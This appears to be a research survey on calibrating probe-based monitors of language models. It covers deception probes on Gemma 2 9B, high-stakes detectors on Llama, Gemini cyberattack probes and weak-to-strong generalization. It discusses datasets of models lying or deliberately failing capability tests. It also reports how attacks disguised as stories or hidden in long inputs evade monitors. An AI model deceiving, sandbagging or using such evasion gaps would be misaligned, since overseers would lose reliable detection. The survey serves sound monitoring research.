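The task model's accuracy on its own training data is worth checking before any new runs. If the model is nearly perfect on that data but much worse on new sentences from the same source, it has probably memorised a training set that is too small. If it does badly on the training data too, the cause is more likely to be its design or training settings, although noisy labels and ambiguous inputs can have the same effect. Trying several learning rates would be an easy next step.

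Training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network also gives a better skyline. The task model starts as the frozen encoder plus the fitted probe, so its initial accuracy is the same as the probe's. If the researcher keeps the version with the best score on separate validation data, it should rarely do much worse than the probe on a test set from the same source. Its lead over the probe estimates how much this encoder improves with further training on the labels. But the task model can still fall short of the best attainable accuracy, because it starts from the original model's weights and may miss a better solution that a different encoder would find.

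## Upper references for probes on large language models

In the translation studies, the skyline was a network trained on the probed labels or a probe on that network's hidden states. Researchers who probe large language models often want to build a monitor, a classifier that runs alongside the model and flags deceptive answers or dangerous requests. For such probes, "skyline" can mean a probe on the same frozen model, trained on examples from the dataset used to test it. Researchers also compare these probes with language models fine-tuned or prompted to predict the same label from the text.

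### A probe trained on the test distribution

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes that detect deception in the answers of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google. They trained the probes on simple factual statements, not on answers the model wrote itself. They ran each statement through the model twice, once after a system prompt instructing it to be honest and once after one instructing it to be deceptive. For each run, they averaged the layer-20 vectors over the statement's tokens (words or pieces of words), leaving out the last five. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from this average which prompt preceded the statement.

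They tested these probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that the model itself wrote, for example when a role gave it a reason to lie or when it deliberately failed a capability test. For the skyline, they trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%.

The measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of deceptive answers caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged (other papers call it AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one:

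AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ is the score of the deceptive answer and s₋ that of the honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, wherever the researcher sets the threshold for raising an alarm.

| Probe | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default pair of prompts | Factual statements | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | Factual statements | 0.721 on average |
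| Best deception-specific pair for each dataset, chosen on test scores | Factual statements | 0.797 on average |
| Skyline | 80% of the tested dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets |

Even if the tenth skyline probe did no better than guessing, the skylines would average at least 0.94, about 0.25 above the default probe. The probes in both groups are logistic regressions on the same frozen model, so the gap comes from the training data. The transferred probes do badly on most datasets even though a linear classifier trained on suitable examples can separate the answers almost perfectly.

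The training data also differ in what the labels mean. The transferred probes learn which instruction preceded a statement, while the skyline probes learn which answers the dataset's creators counted as deceptive. How much this matters varies between datasets. In a game where the model tries to convince a user of something, the default probe already reaches 0.984. Where the model is under pressure to lie about well-known facts, it reaches only 0.374, so it usually gives the honest answer the higher deception score.

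The paper also found that, across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. The training sets all consisted of factual statements, except one that had no facts at all. None contained the real deceptive answers that the skyline adds, so this result does not necessarily contradict the skyline.

### What near-perfect separation leaves open

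A skyline probe can reach an AUC near 1 without detecting deception. If the deceptive answers in a dataset all follow an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction, because the vectors for an answer also carry information about the text before it. Deceptive answers might also be longer or worded more evasively, and the probe may detect those differences instead. A random 80/20 split puts the same cues in the training and test parts, so a high test score doesn't rule out this problem.

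The transferred probes show that such cues are a real danger. The default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX's software problems, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

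It would be useful to test each skyline probe on the other nine datasets. A probe should keep much of its accuracy there if it learned something general about deception, but fall towards 0.5 if it relied on a quirk of its own dataset. Training a classifier on the same 80% using only word counts would show how much of the skyline's accuracy is possible without the model's activations (its internal vectors).

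Some of the test sets are also very small. One dataset has 54 answers, half of them deceptive, so its test set has about 11. If six of those are deceptive, there are 30 pairs of deceptive and honest answers to rank, and one wrong pair lowers the AUC to 0.967. A score of 0.993 or more would therefore mean a perfect ranking, but of only 11 answers, which is weaker evidence than a score with three decimals suggests.

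The 0.797 in the table is another upper reference, which the paper calls a performance ceiling. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and took the highest test score for each dataset. The highest of several noisy scores overstates what someone could achieve by choosing a probe in advance. To check this, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. The same probe scored highest on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

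They also generated a test set for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 of the 16 sets but was among the top three on only eight. They take this as evidence that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can reach the ceiling. That seems optimistic, although matching the prompts to the deception clearly helps.

### Language models as rival monitors

A same-distribution skyline requires labelled examples of the behaviour that the monitor will encounter, which developers often lack. They can more easily compare the probe with a language model that does the same job at a higher cost. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, did this for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They probed layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, a model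 with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. Their main probe combines the vectors of all tokens:

f(A) = softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v.

Each row of A is one token's vector. The learned vector θ_v gives every token a score, and θ_q determines how much that score counts in the weighted average. The probe has only 16,384 weights.

For the fine-tuned references, the researchers replaced the output layer of smaller language models with a linear classifier and trained all the weights on the same synthetic conversations as the probes, about 8,000 in all. These models have 1 to 12 billion weights, because technical limitations kept the researchers from fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model they probed. A probe can outperform these references because it starts from a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy would improve if the probed model itself were fine-tuned.

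The prompted references are not trained on the labels. The researchers showed the model a conversation and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. For each model, they chose whichever of four prompt templates scored best on development data, so the prompted models also benefited slightly from labelled examples. The comparison for Llama-3.3-70B is the closest in the study because the probe and the prompted model use the same weights.

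The AUROC figures below are averages over six datasets from other sources. The compute figures use the paper's formulas for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Average AUROC | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 16 million |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.877 or 0.916 | 16 trillion |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.929 or 0.970 | 141 trillion |

The paper gives two scores for each prompted model, in different appendices, and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which score is used, the probe scores either 0.013 or 0.054 below the prompted version of the same model. The probe uses about a millionth of the compute of the prompted 8-billion-weight model, but only because Llama-3.3-70B has already processed the conversation to answer it. A developer who ran the 70-billion-weight model just to obtain activations would lose this saving.

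Among the fine-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher average AUROC than the probe, while Gemma-3-12B and both 1-billion-parameter models had lower ones. Average AUROC is a poor measure of how a monitor performs when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations trigger an alarm, the best probe catches 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model catches 55%.

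The prompted model is not an upper bound here either. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes further on examples from the development parts of the test datasets. As few as 32 examples improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. This extra training moves the probe towards a same-distribution skyline. However, McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so it is unclear whether a probe or a language model gains more from them.

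GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so every score, including the references, measures agreement with GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes". A more capable model does not necessarily give a higher reference. When DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 reasoned step by step before answering, they reached 0.958 and 0.960, slightly below the 0.970 listed alongside them for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the models interpret "high-stakes" differently and that they tuned the step-by-step prompts less.

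They also provide a lower baseline that the deception study could use. A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same synthetic conversations, did much worse than the attention probe. The probe therefore uses more than individual words, though single words can mislead it. It classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the classification.

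### Probes and prompted classifiers for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with prompted models on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work informed the probes that Google has since deployed. The paper summarises performance as a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows this average and two of its components. "Disguised" attacks are requests that another model rewrote as part of a story or similar narrative.

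| Classifier | Weighted error (%) | Missed attacks in long inputs (%) | Missed disguised attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.06 | 20.65 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 13.42 | 33.87 |
| Attention probe, training includes long inputs | 2.38 | 1.34 | 35.50 |
| Selected probe, short training inputs | 2.64 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Attention probe, short training inputs | 3.53 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
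| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 55.41 | 41.76 |
| Linear probe, short training inputs | 6.18 | 99.13 | 47.56 |

The selected probe comes within 0.6 points of prompted Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, although the uncertainty around these averages is wide. The paper describes a variant of this probe as outperforming all the language models, but the variant's error in the results table is 2.50%, higher than those of Flash and Pro. Elsewhere the paper uses the word "comparable", which is more accurate.

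Different classifiers serve as the upper reference for different kinds of attack. Prompted Flash misses half as many disguised attacks as the selected probe but twice as many attacks in long inputs. A single average hides this reversal, and weighting the kinds of attack differently could change the ranking.

The table's two attention probes can also be compared like transferred and same-distribution probes. Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the share of attacks missed in such inputs from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the activations contained the information the probe needed. It also made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe achieves most of the same improvement with short training inputs. It averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window, so harmless text in a long document dilutes a short attack less. The missed attacks were therefore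 partly due to how the attention probe combined tokens, and not only to a lack of long training inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. The probe classifies the clear cases, and prompted Flash classifies the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. On their test data, this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Flash's score is therefore not an upper limit for a system that includes a probe, because the two classifiers make partly different mistakes.

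### How training quality moves the gap

A comparison between a probe and an upper reference also depends on how well the researchers trained each one. Kramár and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, using public classification datasets and 100 random starts per dataset. They compared these probes with logistic regressions from a 2025 study of the same model by Kantamneni and colleagues. The linear probe from Kramár and colleagues reached a median AUROC of 0.814, while the earlier logistic regression, also a linear classifier, reached 0.944.

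Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training software, which they had optimised for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many weights. They had tuned the learning rates, batch sizes and regularisation for attention probes and used the same settings for the linear one. The difference varies greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Their linear probe | Earlier logistic regression | Their attention probe |
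|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Technology news | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

(The full table covers nine datasets and gives the logistic regression a median of 0.951, whereas the text describes twelve datasets and gives 0.944.)

On technology news, the poorly tuned probe does as well as the earlier one, so a researcher who tested only news topics wouldn't have noticed the problem. Poor tuning may not fully explain the problem. The paper's linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, and a classifier that used only the last token's vector might do better when the decisive word comes at the end.

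How much a more complex probe appears to gain depends on the linear probe it is compared with. The attention probe's median AUROC is 0.975, which is 0.161 higher than the researchers' own linear probe but only 0.031 higher than the earlier logistic regression. They sensibly use the earlier results as the linear reference in their charts. But in another appendix, they compare the best architecture with their own linear probe and find a gap of 0.109, about ten times the average gain from choosing the best random start. A gap of about 0.03 would be only about three times that gain.

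Poor tuning can weaken the upper reference too. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, they varied how many batches they combined before each weight update. On one development dataset, combining 4 batches gave an AUROC of around 0.9, while 128 gave less than 0.7. A researcher who tried only 128 would have made the probe look much better relative to fine-tuning. Even with the better setting, Gemma-3-12B transferred worse to new datasets than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect insufficient tuning. Fine-tuning can also lose accuracy for other reasons on data that differs from the training data, as in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments.

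### Performance gap recovered

Work on a different problem has made the comparison with a fine-tuned ceiling into a standard score. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their experiment has three steps. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels and use it to label new examples. They then fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those partly wrong labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

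PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model),

where each term is a score on the same test set. This is the fraction of the distance from floor to skyline, with the weak model as the floor.

When a model comparable to GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. When supervisor and student differed most in size, adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

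The ceiling in Burns and colleagues' experiment only approximates what they describe as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". Fine-tuning on true labels can teach the model something new, which would put the ceiling too high, while too few labels or poor tuning would put it too low, as with any trained skyline.

The ceiling model also needs any extra preparation the student gets. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without preference labels. This also improved models trained on true labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same preparation. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the preparation raises the student's score from 62% to 66% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%. The student's new PGR would be 30% with the old ceiling but 25% with the new one. In the actual experiment, the preparation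 still improved the PGR by roughly 10 to 20% after the ceiling was adjusted.

The same study directly compares linear probes with fine-tuning on a selection of language tasks. When both were trained on true labels, probes on the final activations averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuning the whole model gave 82%. The fine-tuned model started from the same weights as the probed model, unlike in the study of high-stakes conversations. Burns and colleagues conclude that, for most of these tasks, the final activations don't represent the best solution in a completely linear form.

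They then fine-tuned the model on the weak model's labels before training the linear probe on true ones. The probe's accuracy rose to 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Even partly wrong labels had made the correct answers easier for a linear classifier to extract. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how the activations were arranged, although the weak labels also provided some information about the tasks.

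Later studies have kept the performance gap recovered (PGR) as their score. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three steps and the same formula. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) applies the method to image recognition and questions whether it would work for systems far more capable than their supervisors. With a ceiling of 0.74, the PGR was high when the weak model's accuracy was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline on chess puzzles when they made the student larger, but on language tasks the PGR rose with the student's size.

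A falling PGR also doesn't necessarily mean the student gains less over its supervisor. With a ceiling of 0.74, a PGR of 75% is a gain of 0.03 over a weak model that scores 0.70, but a PGR of 30% is a gain of 0.06 over one that scores 0.54.
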